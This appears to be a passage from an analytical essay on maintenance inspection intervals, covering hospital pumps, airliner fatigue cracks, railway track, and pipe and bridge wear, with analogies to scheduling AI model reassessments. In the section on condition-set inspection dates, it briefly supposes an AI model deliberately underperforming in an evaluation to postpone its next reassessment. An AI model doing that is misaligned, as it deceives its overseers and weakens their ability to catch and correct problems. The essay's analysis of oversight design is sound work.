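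Wang later tried asking three to five experts about each major type of failure. Each expert divided the possible delay times into at most five ranges and gave a probability for each. The analyst then took a weighted average of their answers. This took hours instead of months, but the experts still struggled with the question, and Wang advised working through an example with them first. In a more recent method, experts estimate things they can observe instead of delay times, such as how many breakdowns occur between inspections and how many defects an inspection finds. The analyst works out which delay times would produce those numbers and updates the result as records accumulate.

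An AI developer that keeps old versions of its models can answer the technicians' first question better than they can. After an incident, it can test each version to see when the problem first showed up. But it can't use the saved models to answer the second question, how much longer the problem could have gone on without causing harm, because that depends on what users would have done.

### What the pump records showed

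Hope Hospital in Salford kept a history card for each piece of medical equipment, listing its breakdowns, inspections and repairs. Baker and Wang used the cards in *Estimating the delay-time distribution of faults in repairable machinery from failure data* (1992) to see if they could estimate delay times without asking anyone. They studied 105 volumetric pumps and 35 peristaltic pumps, the latter from the intensive care, neurosurgery and heart units. Wang (1992), in *Modelling Condition Monitoring Inspection Using the Delay-Time Concept*, a doctoral thesis, gives the counts for the three parts that caused the most trouble:

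| Part | Breakdowns | Inspections that found a defect | Inspections that found none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure transducer (volumetric pumps) | 80 | 20 | 323 |
| Battery (peristaltic pumps) | 36 | 18 | 230 |
| Door-pad (peristaltic pumps) | 4 | 49 | 231 |

Even these raw counts contain some information about delay times. The hospital inspected its pumps about every six months. The inspections caught 49 of the 53 defects in door-pads but only 20 of the 100 in pressure transducers, which measure pressure in the pump. The transducers' defects presumably led to failure much faster.

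To get from counts to a distribution, Baker and Wang calculated how probable each pump's history would be under given assumptions. Suppose that a pump passes a perfect inspection at age t₁ and breaks down at age t₂. The defect must have appeared at some age u between the two, and its delay time was t₂ − u. If g is the probability density of the age at which defects appear and f is the density of the delay time, the density of this breakdown is

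∫ g(u)·f(t₂ − u) du, for u from t₁ to t₂

If an inspection at t₂ finds the defect before it causes a breakdown, the delay time must have been longer than t₂ − u, so 1 − F(t₂ − u) replaces f(t₂ − u). Multiplying the results for all the pumps gives the probability of the whole set of records, and a computer searches for the distributions that maximise this probability. Extra parameters always improve the fit, so Baker and Wang used a standard criterion that penalises each one.

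The fitted distributions imply that, on average, a new transducer developed a defect after about a year and a half and failed about 57 days later. For batteries, the averages were about three and a half years and 108 days. Both parts were more likely to develop a defect as they aged. Once a defect had appeared, the daily chance of failure stayed constant, so the delay times were exponential and their average is a poor guide to how much warning any one defect will give.

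The method behind these figures worked on simulated records, but not precisely. In eight simulations with perfect inspections and a true delay-time rate of 0.625, the estimates ranged from 0.34 to 0.85. On the real records, the fitted model predicted the timing of events well for batteries and door-pads, but not for transducers. A standard measure of misfit for transducers was 72.5, when a good model would have scored about 8. The manufacturer had replaced a whole batch of transducers with a newer version, and the cards did not show which of the old ones had already failed, so some breakdowns were probably recorded as routine replacements.

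Baker and Wang's follow-up, *Developing and testing the delay-time model* (1993), relaxes several of the assumptions. According to the thesis, allowing for the age of the pump improved the model's fit for batteries. A new battery in a ten-year-old pump developed defects, and failed from them, at about twice the rate of one in a new pump, so replacing the battery did not fully renew the system. The inspections seemed neither to harm nor to improve the pumps, unlike the fast cold starts that wore out emergency diesels.

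For door-pads, the model fitted better when it allowed inspections to miss defects. The estimated detection probability was only 0.17, but it was based on just four breakdowns, and Wang warned against taking it seriously. Door-pads may wear gradually, with no clear point at which a defect appears. Allowing for missed defects did not improve the fit for the other two parts, but this is weak evidence that their inspections caught every defect, because the model fitted the transducers badly.

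Records also contain little information about schedules that nobody has tried. If technicians inspect every six months, they rarely see how a defect develops over a longer period, because by then they have repaired it or the pump has broken down. A hospital that wants to know whether yearly inspections would be safe must extrapolate or ask its technicians.

24x7 Magazine (2015), a trade publication on medical equipment maintenance, reported that ECRI, an American organisation that evaluates medical devices, thought pumps should need no real preventive maintenance apart from battery changes. ECRI reasoned that most failures are random, so a pump might pass an inspection one week and fail the next. A pump that does so may still have given warning between the inspection and the failure. If transducer defects last 57 days on average, about one in nine causes a failure within a week of becoming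 visible. The hospital's technicians did find 20 defective transducers before they failed. But if most pump failures give no warning, as at the copper works, ECRI is right that inspecting more often would achieve little.

### The price of a failed pump

The history cards contained no costs, so the hospital staff estimated them. They put an inspection at £15 for either type of pump, and the repair of a defect found at an inspection at £50 for a volumetric pump and £70 for a peristaltic one. They found it extremely difficult to put a price on a failure, because a pump that stops when a patient needs it could do harm that far outweighs the value of the pump. They settled on £2,000 for a volumetric pump and £1,000 for a peristaltic one.

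To find the best interval, Wang divided the expected cost of one cycle, from a new part to its replacement, by the expected length of the cycle. Each cycle includes several inspections and ends in a breakdown or a repair after an inspection. The best interval was about 30 days for volumetric pumps and about 70 days for peristaltic pumps, both far shorter than the hospital's six months. Based on the fitted figures, about 70% of transducer defects cause a breakdown with six-monthly inspections, compared with about 22% with monthly inspections.

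Wang cautioned that a different estimate of the failure cost would have led to a different recommendation. Repeating the calculation for volumetric pumps with other failure costs gives roughly the following:

| Cost of a failure | Best interval | Cost of monthly inspections, relative to the best | Cost of six-monthly inspections, relative to the best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £500 | 70 days | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
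| £2,000 | 1 month | the same | 1.9 times |
| £10,000 | 10 days | 1.5 times | 4 times |

If a failure cost less than about £550, the hospital's six-monthly schedule would be cheaper than the monthly one that Wang's figures support. The case for changing the schedule therefore depends on the cost of a failure, which the staff could hardly estimate. Scarf and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in their example, where the best interval fell by more than two-thirds when a failure cost ten times as much as a planned replacement instead of two and a half times. The best interval in these models depends on how much more a failure costs than a repair made in time, and that difference grows faster, in percentage terms, than the cost of the failure itself.

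*A delay-time model for repairable machinery* (1997) shows how to estimate the best inspection interval for medical equipment, along with its margin of error, from the dates of failures and the number of defects found. That margin reflects only uncertainty about the defects and their delay times. Choosing an interval also requires deciding how much weight to give harm to a patient, and better maintenance records would not settle that.

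The hospital could choose sensibly without knowing the true cost of a failure. Across the range from £500 to £10,000, monthly inspections never cost more than one and a half times the minimum, while six-monthly inspections can cost four times the minimum. Inspecting too rarely can be very expensive if failures are worse than expected, whereas each unnecessary inspection wastes only £15. An AI developer that cannot price the harm from a failure could compare reassessment intervals in the same way, and rule out those that do badly when the harm is at the upper end of its plausible range.

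## Airliner fatigue cracks: intervals set by a safety limit

Aircraft manufacturers schedule inspections for cracks so that an airliner's structure can always carry the loads that regulators specify. Inspectors must find a crack before it weakens the structure below that limit. Manufacturers can therefore set the interval without guessing what a failure would cost, which the staff at Hope Hospital had to do for a failed pump. They consider the price of an inspection only when choosing between ways to stay within the limit.

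Cabin pressure stretches an airliner's skin on every flight, and the skin relaxes as the aircraft descends. Over thousands of flights, the metal fatigues and tiny cracks form at rivet holes and other places where stress concentrates. Further flights lengthen the cracks, so engineers measure a fuselage's age mainly in flight cycles (one per flight) rather than hours.

### From crack growth to an interval

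*CS 25.571 Damage tolerance and fatigue evaluation of structure* (2017), a rule from the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, requires manufacturers to show that an airliner will avoid catastrophic failure from fatigue, corrosion, manufacturing defects or accidental damage throughout its operational life. Manufacturers usually do this by making the structure damage-tolerant, meaning that it keeps its required strength with a crack in it long enough for inspectors to find and repair the crack. The US version of the rule has included damage tolerance since 1978.

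The FAA, the US regulator, explains how to calculate the interval in its guidance on fatigue in aircraft already in service. Engineers first establish two crack sizes. The detectable size is the smallest crack that an average inspector can find reliably with the chosen method. The critical size is the one at which the structure has only the minimum required strength left. Engineers then estimate L, the number of flights a crack takes to grow from the detectable size to the critical one. L is a kind of delay time, except that it ends when the structure is too weak to meet the rule, which is normally well before it breaks. The inspection interval is

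T = L/K

where K is a safety factor of at least 2. Inspectors then have at least two opportunities to find each crack.

Suppose a crack in a skin panel doubles in length every 3,000 flights, inspectors can reliably find it at 5 mm, and it becomes critical at 80 mm. The crack doubles four times between 5 mm and 80 mm, so L is 12,000 flights. With K = 2, the airline must inspect the panel every 6,000 flights, or every three years for an aircraft that makes 2,000 flights a year. With K = 3, it must inspect every 4,000 flights.

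A more sensitive method that finds cracks at 2.5 mm adds one doubling to L and lengthens the first interval from 6,000 flights to 7,500. Manufacturers often weigh the cost of a better method against the inspections it saves. If no method makes L long enough for practical inspections, the manufacturer must have the part replaced or modified.

A new panel should have no crack as long as 5 mm, so its first inspection can come later than the repeat interval would require. Engineers assume that the part left the factory with a small flaw. For a rivet hole, EASA gives 1.27 mm as an example of the largest probable flaw and 0.127 mm as a typical one. At the growth rate in the example, a 1.27 mm crack takes about 18,000 flights to reach 80 mm, so the first inspection is due at half that, 9,000 flights. Starting from the typical flaw would delay it to 14,000. Manufacturers must assume the larger flaw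 where a single part carries the whole load, or where they cannot show that staff would notice a part's failure before the rest of the structure failed.

The formula contains no costs and no hazard rate. Aircraft engineers assume that a crack exists, whereas the cap on undetected generator failures depended on how often generators fail. This approach might appeal to an AI developer with very few recorded failures, but the developer would have to know how quickly a detectable problem becomes dangerous.

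An error in L also matters more than an error in an input to the square-root rule, because the interval is proportional to L. If cracks grow twice as fast as the engineers calculated, each crack in the example gets one inspection instead of two. If they grow three times as fast, a third of the cracks reach the critical size with no inspection at all. The safety factor has to cover both errors in the growth rate and cracks that inspectors miss, and a factor of 2 leaves little room for both.

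### The chance of missing a crack every time

As in the delay-time model, the chance that K independent inspections all miss a crack is (1 − r)ᴷ.

| Detection probability | Missed by one inspection | Missed by two | Missed by three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 9% | 2.7% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

At a detection probability of 0.9, moving from two inspections to three takes 50% more work and cuts missed cracks by 90%. The table may overstate the chance of missing a crack in plain view, because cracks become easier to see as they grow. With the 6,000-flight interval, a crack measures between 5 and 20 mm at the first inspection and between 20 and 80 mm at the second.

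But repeated inspections can all miss a crack for the same reason. In April 2018, a fan blade broke off in an engine on Southwest Airlines Flight 1380, and debris hit the fuselage and killed a passenger. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues Final Report On Southwest 1380 Accident*, the crack had probably started before an overhaul in 2012, when the standard dye test missed it. Carrier Management, an insurance publication, reported that seven visual inspections since late 2012 had not found any cracks either. If each of the seven had an independent 50% chance of finding the crack, there was a less than 1% chance that all of them would miss it.

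Inspections may have missed cracks in the blades, which is a simpler explanation than a run of bad luck, though some such runs will occur among thousands of blades. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, had looked into a similar failure in 2016 and found cracks growing under a coating on the blades, where a visual inspection might miss them. The engine's manufacturer then introduced ultrasonic tests, which work through the coating, and eddy-current tests, which use an electric current induced in the metal.

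If even a small proportion of cracks are hidden from an inspection method, repeated inspections miss more cracks than the table shows. Suppose that a method finds 90% of cracks on average, but never finds the 5% that are in certain places. It then finds about 95% of the others. Two inspections miss 5.3% of all cracks instead of 1%, and three miss 5.0% instead of 0.1%. The third inspection finds very few additional cracks, while a single inspection with a different method could find most of those that remain.

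Detection probabilities measured elsewhere may not apply either. The FAA warns manufacturers against using a published figure if the staff, equipment, lighting or cleanliness in the original test differed from those in a real hangar.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988 a Boeing 737-200 flying from Hilo to Honolulu had just reached 24,000 feet when 18 feet of the upper fuselage tore away. The escaping air swept a flight attendant overboard to her death. Eight other people suffered serious injuries, and the pilots landed the aircraft on Maui. It had made 89,680 flights in 35,496 hours, an average of 24 minutes each.

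The FAA's account of the accident, *Boeing 737-200*, traces the failure to the joints between skin panels. On early 737s the panels overlapped by about three inches and were fastened with three rows of rivets, but Boeing meant the adhesive between the panels to carry the load from cabin pressure. The adhesive was difficult to apply, and some areas never bonded properly. Moisture got into the gaps, caused corrosion and separated more of the joint. The rivets then carried the load, and the sharp edge of each rivet hole concentrated the stress. Cracks grew from many neighbouring holes and suddenly joined.

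Boeing's engineers had planned for a single long crack. Straps attached to the skin were supposed to stop it, and the skin would then flap open and let the air out in a controlled way. *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes*, a paper in NASA's archive, gives about 40 inches as the largest opening the design should have allowed. The actual opening was more than five times as long because a row of small cracks had weakened the skin on the far side of each strap.

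Boeing classified a large flap of open skin as obvious damage, so it left the fuselage skin out of the extra inspections it designed for older aircraft on damage-tolerance principles. Several tests and the fleet's record seemed to support this decision. Boeing had also tested half a fuselage for the equivalent of two service lives without producing fatigue cracks. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1989), a letter to the FAA after the accident, suggested that this was probably because the adhesive on the test fuselage had bonded well.

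Aloha's mechanics still examined the skin during heavy maintenance every 15,000 flight hours, more often than the 20,000 Boeing recommended. But Aloha's aircraft made about twice as many flights per hour as Boeing had assumed, so they made one and a half times as many flights between inspections as Boeing had planned for. In the earlier example, the same increase would lengthen the interval from 6,000 flights to 9,000, and two-thirds of cracks would get only one inspection before they became critical. At a detection probability of 0.9, the chance of missing a crack would rise from 1% to 7%.

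The airline also split each heavy check into 52 packages spread over eight years, so nobody examined a whole aircraft at once. Staff did some of this work overnight on aircraft that had to fly the next morning. One inspector who found cracks in an Aloha joint had two hours of formal training in crack-detection methods, as did the colleague who first trained him on the job.

After airlines reported cracks in service, Boeing advised them in 1987 to inspect all the joints of this type. The FAA required inspections only of the two joints most likely to crack, partly because of the work involved. A different joint failed, and Aloha had already found a 7.5-inch crack in the same place on another of its 737s. Investigators also found cracks in a joint the airline had inspected, which the required eddy-current test should have revealed. They could not determine whether staff had done the test badly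 or skipped it. On the day of the accident, a passenger noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding but did not report it.

The accident is good evidence that a model of damage can become inaccurate as an aircraft ages. The model assumed one crack in a sound joint, but by 1988 this aircraft had many cracks in a failing one. However, the model had been wrong for some of these aircraft since they left the factory, because faulty adhesive had weakened their joints, and ageing made that weakness dangerous. Airlines had reported corrosion in the joints as early as 1970, and Boeing had changed the design in 1972.

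The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the accident was the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme to detect the damage. Inspecting more often would not have corrected the decision to exclude the skin from the special inspections, and it might not have helped inspectors who had hardly any training. Five months before the accident, Boeing engineers examined the fleet and reported that the aircraft with the most flights were in poor structural condition, but they discussed this only with the airline. An FAA team that visited a month later mostly looked at manuals and records. An AI reassessment that checks documents without running new tests on the model could miss a problem in the same way.

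### When inspection is not enough

The crack-growth calculation is wrong when cracks join, even if each crack grows at the expected rate. Suppose that every rivet hole in a row has a crack, and that neighbouring cracks meet when each is 10 mm long. Inspectors can find cracks at 5 mm, so they have only 3,000 flights, the time a crack takes to double in length, to find them before the joint fails. With inspections every 6,000 flights, half of such joints would fail before an inspection could find the cracks. In a real joint, neighbouring cracks also weaken the metal between them, which can leave even less time.

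EASA uses the term "widespread fatigue damage" for cracks that are large and numerous enough to weaken a structure below its required strength. It warns in its guidance that inspectors are unlikely to find small cracks reliably enough when they must check many points over a large area. Inspections can therefore only supplement replacing or modifying the affected structure.

The FAA (1998) revised its rules in response, requiring full-scale fatigue tests to show that widespread damage would not occur within an aircraft's planned service life. Other measures after the accident included compulsory corrosion programmes and, in 2002, orders to replace parts of the skin along the joints of the affected 737s.

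Regulators later added a limit of validity, the number of flights or hours for which evidence supports the maintenance programme. FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011) explains that no airliner may fly beyond this limit. A manufacturer can extend it, usually by doing more full-scale testing. If the tests are still running when a new model enters service, each aircraft may make only half as many flights as the test airframe has simulated, so 40,000 simulated flights permit 20,000 real ones.

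An AI developer could limit a safety claim in a similar way. If it had tested a model on tasks of up to 200 steps, it might let customers use the model only for tasks of up to 100 steps until it had tested longer ones. The factor of two would be a guess, because nobody has the equivalent of decades of fatigue data for AI models.

Repairs can also lead to cracks in places that are harder to inspect. In 1989 the NTSB warned that replacing the upper row of rivets on the 737s would let the aircraft fly long enough for cracks to develop in the lower row, where the outer skin would hide them. Nine years later, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, maintenance staff took apart a joint on a Boeing 727 and found a hidden 20-inch crack along the lower row of rivet holes.

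Engineers still disagree about when their calculations should include several cracks at once. A working group of ARAC (2023), the FAA's rulemaking advisory committee, considered a clearer definition of when this becomes necessary and split six to six. The airlines in the group and the manufacturers Gulfstream and Textron supported the proposal. Airbus, Boeing and four other manufacturers opposed it, arguing that the definition was vague and that each company should decide from its own knowledge of its aircraft. The FAA backed the idea, but the proposal did not get enough votes for the group to recommend it.

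A more recent accident raises the same question about unexpected kinds of damage. In November 2025, a UPS Boeing MD-11 cargo plane crashed after take-off from Louisville, and investigators found fatigue cracks in the structure that held one of its engines. According to AviationPros' *Boeing MD-11 plane that crashed had fatigue cracks, NTSB says*, the plane was not yet due for the detailed inspections of these parts, which the schedule set at 28,000 and 29,200 flights.

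LEO Weekly (2026), a Louisville newspaper, reported that Boeing had told airlines in 2011 about earlier failures of a bearing in the same engine mount, but had concluded that the failures would not endanger a flight. A UPS engineering director testified at an NTSB hearing that the broken bearings had damaged the metal lugs around them, leading to the accident (Aviation Week, *UPS accident probe finds trail missed clues*). UPS has an interest in that explanation. If it is right, a first inspection timed for ordinary fatigue came too late for lugs that a broken bearing had already damaged.

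### Parts with no wear-out age

An age limit makes sense for an airframe because flights add damage, and an aircraft that flies long enough without modification is certain to develop widespread cracking. Airlines once assumed that the rest of the aircraft aged in much the same way and, according to WBDG, that the only difficulty was finding the right age limit for each item.

Nowlan and Heap tested this belief against United Airlines' records, sorting components into six patterns by how the chance of failure changed with age. ReliaMag's *The Six Failure Patterns* reports that only 4% of components followed the bathtub curve, which NIST describes as the usual pattern for products. Including that 4%, only 11% showed any wear-out. The other 89% had no wear-out period, so an age limit could not make them more reliable. These percentages come from one airline's equipment in the 1970s and may not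 hold elsewhere.

Overhauling parts at a fixed age can cause extra failures if newly overhauled parts are more likely to fail than those that have run for a while. Suppose a component fails at a rate of 2 per 10,000 hours during its first 500 hours and 1 per 10,000 hours after that. It will fail 1.05 times on average over 10,000 hours if it is left in place with minor repairs as needed. Overhauling it every 2,000 hours restarts the riskier period each time and raises the average to 1.25 failures.

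AVweb's *The Savvy Aviator #47* stresses that the findings concerned components outside the aircraft's structure. Some structural parts still have a fixed life. EASA names landing gear as the only common case where a manufacturer may show that inspecting for cracks is impractical. The manufacturer then divides the life the part reached in testing by a safety factor, normally about 3, and requires airlines to replace the part at the resulting age even if it looks perfect.

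For most other components, airlines moved from overhauls at fixed ages to condition-based maintenance, which let healthy components stay in service and reduced costs.

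## Railway track: letting measured condition set the next inspection

Railways repair track according to its condition, but they usually inspect it on a fixed schedule. Passing trains gradually push the rails out of position, vertically and sideways. Every few months a measuring train records how far the rails have moved, and where they have moved too far, a tamping machine lifts the track and packs the stones beneath it. The next measuring run comes at the usual time, whatever the last one found. *Bayesian Multivariate Track Geometry Degradation Modelling and its use in Condition-Based Inspection* (Truong-Ba, Rebello and colleagues, 2023) shows how a railway could use the latest readings to choose the date of the next run.

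### Eighteen kilometres of track in Queensland

The study covers 18 km of a suburban line in Queensland, Australia. A measuring train runs over it every three months, give or take a month, and takes a reading every 25 cm. The researchers divided the line into 182 segments of about 100 metres and used the largest vertical and sideways deviations from each.

The railway's standards set four limits for each kind of deviation. A segment that exceeds the lowest limit needs tamping within three months, and the next two limits shorten the deadline to a month and then a week. A segment that exceeds the highest limit needs tamping immediately, and the researchers counted exceeding that limit as a failure.

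They modelled the deviation as a Wiener process, in which a quantity drifts at some average rate but also moves up and down at random. Over d months, the change follows a normal distribution with mean μ·d and variance σ²·d. The deviation can therefore shrink without any repair, as it did in some of the railway's readings. Most segments had a similar μ, but σ varied widely and explained more of the difference in how fast segments deteriorated than μ did.

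Truong-Ba and colleagues had no figures for the cost of maintenance or the risk from bad track, so they could not look for the cheapest interval. Instead, they started from the risk the railway already accepts under its existing schedule. The worst case under that schedule is a segment whose measured deviation is just below the lowest limit, because nobody arranges a repair and the next run is three months away. They calculated the probability that such a segment would reach the highest limit in that time. For each longer interval, they found the largest deviation at which the probability would be no greater. This method is much like Nakagawa's cap on dead generators, except that the cap here comes from current practice.

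For a single kind of deviation, the rule comes down to a short formula. Let D be the highest limit, and let z be the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the acceptable probability. Staff can leave a segment for d months if its deviation is below

D − μ·d − z·σ·√d

Suppose D is 20 mm, μ is 0.2 mm a month, σ is 1 mm over one month, and the acceptable probability is 1 in 1,000, which makes z about 3.1. The next inspection can then wait three months if a segment measures below 14.0 mm, six months if below 11.2 mm, and nine months if below 8.9 mm. Most of this safety margin covers random movement rather than average drift.

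The study's own thresholds follow a similar pattern:

| Next run | Vertical deviation below | Sideways deviation below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In 3 months | 14 mm | 21 mm |
| In 4 months | 11 mm | 18.5 mm |
| In 5 months | 9 mm | 16.5 mm |
| In 6 months | 6.5 mm | 14 mm |
| In 9 months | 1 mm | 8.5 mm |

A segment with a vertical deviation of 8 mm and a sideways deviation of 15 mm can wait five months.

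The researchers ran 2,000 ten-year simulations of the track under each schedule. Letting the readings set the next inspection date saved only two or three inspection runs out of about 40, with the same number of repairs and failures. The saving was small because the train inspects the whole line at once, so the worst of the 182 segments sets the date for all of them. If each segment independently had a 99% chance of being good enough for a longer interval, all 182 would be good enough only 16% of the time. Tamping also limited the saving because it left many segments fairly uneven. In simulations with better tamping, the new schedule saved more inspection runs.

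Even this saving depends on how well the model predicts sudden deterioration. The researchers held back the last three readings for each segment and compared them with the model's predictions. About 5.3% of the readings were worse than the model's 95% range, roughly twice the expected share of about 2.5%. The thresholds in the table depend on these rare bad readings. The model also leaves out train speed, tonnage, soil and weather, any of which could change how quickly the track deteriorates.

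### Wear that only increases

Engineers most often use a gamma process to model damage that only accumulates, such as corrosion in a pipe. A model that lets wear decrease would be wrong here, because a corroding pipe does not grow thicker again. In a review of maintenance models, Mazzuchi, van Noortwijk and Kallen give the gamma process as an example of a proper model of deterioration.

*Unified Modelling of Infrastructure Asset Performance Deterioration* (Chen and Yuan, 2025) sets out the properties of the gamma process. Wear starts at zero, and the amounts added in separate periods are independent of each other. If the process is stationary, the wear added over t years follows a gamma distribution with shape α·t and scale β. The added wear is never negative, and it has mean α·β·t and variance α·β²·t.

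Two pipes can lose metal at the same average rate but differ greatly in how predictable the loss is. If α is 1 a year and β is 1 mm, a pipe loses 9 mm on average in nine years, with a standard deviation of 3 mm. If α is 100 a year and β is 0.01 mm, the average is the same but the standard deviation is only 0.3 mm, so an owner who knows the pipe's age hardly needs to measure the loss.

The usual policy for such a pipe has a control limit, M, below the level at which it fails. If an inspection finds less wear than M, staff leave the pipe alone. If it finds more, they replace the pipe, and if the pipe has already failed, they replace it at a much higher cost. The owner has to choose both M and the inspection interval T. As with the infusion pumps, the long-run cost per year is the expected cost of one cycle divided by its expected length:

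C(T, M) = (c_i·N + c_p·(1 − P) + c_f·P) / E

Here c_i is the cost of an inspection, c_p the cost of a planned replacement and c_f the cost of a failure. N is the expected number of inspections in a cycle, P is the probability that the cycle ends in a failure, and E is the cycle's expected length in years.

In this example, the first pipe (α = 1, β = 1 mm) fails once it has lost 10 mm. An inspection costs $1,000, a planned replacement $20,000, and a failure $200,000, including the new pipe. Staff discover a failure at the next inspection.

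With yearly inspections, the wear added between one inspection and the next is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 mm. It takes M + 1 inspections on average to find wear above M. The exponential distribution has no memory, so the amount by which the wear exceeds M also averages 1 mm, and the pipe has already failed with probability e^(−(10 − M)). The cost per year is therefore

1,000 + (20,000 + 180,000·e^(−(10 − M))) / (M + 1)

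The cost is lowest, at about $4,330, when the limit M is 6 mm. With a limit of 4 mm, staff replace pipes too early and the cost rises to $5,090. With a limit of 8 mm, 14% of pipes fail and the cost is $5,930.

Repeating the calculation for longer intervals, and for an owner who never inspects and replaces every pipe at a fixed age, gives these results:

| Policy | Best control limit | Pipes that fail | Cost per year |
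| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspect every year | 6.0 mm | 1.8% | $4,330 |
| Inspect every 2 years | 5.0 mm | 2.4% | $4,230 |
| Inspect every 3 years | 4.2 mm | 3.2% | $4,480 |
| Replace every 5 years without inspecting | none | 2.9% | $5,050 |

The owner should inspect every two years, which costs 16% less than replacing pipes by age. The interval matters little if the owner adjusts the limit to match. An owner who moved from yearly to three-yearly inspections but kept the 6 mm limit would see 12% of pipes fail and would pay $5,440 a year, more than with no inspections.

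### The same bridge, two answers

Chen and Yuan made the same kind of calculation for real bridges in Ontario, Canada. Inspectors there score each bridge from 100 down to 0, and the researchers counted a score of 40 as failure. They assumed costs of $1 for an inspection, $100 for a planned replacement and $500 for a failure, though only the ratios between these costs matter.

They fitted two versions of the gamma process to one bridge's eight inspection scores. In the first, the average score levels off as it nears zero, but an individual bridge's predicted score can still fall below zero, even though real scores cannot. The second version prevents this. The two versions predict very similar average scores.

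Under the first version, the best plan is to inspect every 6.3 years and replace the bridge once its score drops to 47. This costs $1.91 a year, 23% less than replacing it at a fixed age of 45 years. Under the second, the best plan is to inspect every 8.5 years and replace the bridge once its score drops to 46. This costs $1.68 a year, only 5% less than replacing it at 59 years. For another bridge, replacement at a fixed age is cheaper under the first version, at $4.32 a year compared with $4.79 for inspections, but inspections are cheaper under the second, at $4.33 compared with $5.01.

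Chen and Yuan prefer the second version, which was the best of eight models for 42% of the 267 bridges they studied. But a few scores from a bridge still far from failure aren't enough to predict how its condition will change near the end of its life, and the value of inspecting depends on that change. An AI developer extrapolating from a few model generations would have the same difficulty.

### Setting the next date at each inspection

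Chen and Yuan's plans set the same interval to the next inspection for a bridge that scores 95 as for one that scores 50. *A dependent complex degrading system with non-periodic inspection times* (Castro and Landesa, 2024) shortens the interval as damage grows, as the Queensland proposal did. In its model, defects such as cracks in nuclear plant components start at random and grow by a gamma process, and each new defect makes the existing ones grow faster.

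If an inspection finds n defects and the largest has reached a size of w, the time to the next inspection is

max(T_min, T·kⁿ·(1 − w/M))

T is the interval when there are no defects, k is a number below 1 that shortens the interval for each defect found, and T_min is the time staff need to prepare an inspection.

In one example, the equipment fails when a defect reaches size 8, k is 0.95 and T_min is 1. An inspection costs 50, a planned replacement 300 and a replacement after failure 400, and each unit of downtime costs another 100. The cheapest plan has T = 6.6 and a control limit of about 6.1. If an inspection finds a single defect at half the limit, the next inspection comes 3.1 units of time later. If it finds two defects and the larger has reached size 4, the next comes 2.1 units later. These figures are rough because Castro and Landesa tried only six values of T and five of M.

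They also assume that inspections are perfect, which matters more when the measured condition sets the next inspection than when the schedule is fixed. A reading that is too low leads staff to leave a bad part in place and also postpones the inspection that might have revealed the mistake. An AI model that deliberately underperformed in an evaluation could delay its next reassessment in the same way.

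### Acting at a threshold

Staff can also act when a measurement reaches a threshold instead of setting the next inspection date. In *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, Åström and Bernhardsson (1999) calculated how much better this works than acting at fixed intervals.

Imagine an instrument whose error drifts at random, with no tendency to go one way or the other, until a technician resets it to zero. Choose the units so that the average squared error grows by 1 per unit of time after a reset. If the technician resets the instrument every h units of time, the squared error averages t at time t after a reset, and its average over the whole interval is

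(1/h)·∫₀ʰ t dt = h/2

If the technician instead resets the instrument only when the error reaches d in either direction, the average time between resets is d², because the squared error grows by 1 per unit of time on average and has to reach d². We can compare the two methods at the same number of resets by setting d² equal to h.

The instrument spends most of its time near zero, because every reset returns it there and it never gets past d. Åström and Bernhardsson show that the probability density of the error x falls in a straight line on either side of zero, from a peak of 1/d to nothing at a distance of d. It is (d − |x|)/d², and the average squared error is

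∫ x²·(d − |x|)/d² dx = d²/6 = h/6, for x from −d to d

With the same number of resets, resetting the instrument when its error reaches a threshold therefore leaves one third of the average squared error that a fixed schedule leaves. Under a fixed schedule, some resets happen when the instrument has hardly drifted, while at other times a large error remains until the next date. The advantage of a threshold is greater for unstable systems, in which an error tends to compound, especially when resets are far apart.

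The calculation assumes that the technician can see the error continuously and accurately. Åström and Bernhardsson also give an approximate formula for a technician who checks only at intervals of a:

d²·(1/6 + (5/6)·a/(a + d²))

If the technician checks ten times in the average period between resets, this comes to about a quarter of d², compared with half of d² for resets at fixed intervals. Frequent checks preserve much of the advantage, but the calculation counts only the resets, not the checks.

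Measuring runs are a large part of the expense of inspecting a railway, as tests are in an AI reassessment, so a threshold helps only if staff have something cheap to monitor between full inspections. Anthropic has used the amount of computation used in training as a trigger for reassessing its models, and this is cheap to track. So are the errors of a prediction model in service, which can prompt its owner to retrain it. The threefold result applies to these signals only to the extent that they track what matters, and training computation does not reflect the new techniques that outsiders discover.

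A threshold can also trigger several actions in quick succession if the measured quantity changes fast. According to *Sporadic event-based control of first-order linear stochastic systems*, any real system therefore needs a minimum time between actions, like T_min in Castro and Landesa's rule. If each reassessment takes months, that minimum could be long enough for another trigger to arrive before the first reassessment ends.

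### What reduces the advantage

de Jonge, Teunter and Tinga (2017), in *The influence of practical factors on the benefits of condition-based maintenance*, reviewed earlier comparisons of condition-based and time-based maintenance and found that each relied on a few examples. They then varied the assumptions systematically. The benefit of condition-based maintenance depended strongly on how the equipment deteriorates, how severe failures are, how long a repair takes to set up, how accurate the measurements are, and how much the level of wear at failure varies. The pipe and bridge examples can show roughly how much each factor matters.

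If the pipe wore as steadily as the second one described earlier, with α = 100, replacing it every nine years without inspections would cost about $2,230 a year. Even an owner who knew exactly when each pipe would fail would pay about $2,000 a year. Inspections could therefore save at most about $230 a year, before subtracting their own cost.

Inspections save more when failures are more severe. Under the first version of the model, they save 16% for Chen and Yuan's first bridge when a failure costs twice as much as a planned replacement, and 26% when it costs ten times as much. Under the second version, they save only 2% and 6%.

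Condition-based maintenance saves less when replacements take a long time to plan, because the pipe keeps corroding in the meantime. An owner who replaces pipes by age avoids this loss because the replacement date is known years ahead. If a replacement takes a year to arrange, an owner who inspects every two years has to lower the control limit that triggers it from 5.0 mm to 3.6 mm, and the saving over replacement by age falls from 16% to 10%. If it takes two years, the saving falls to 4%. An AI developer that needs months to build a new safeguard would likewise have to set its trigger well below the level of danger.

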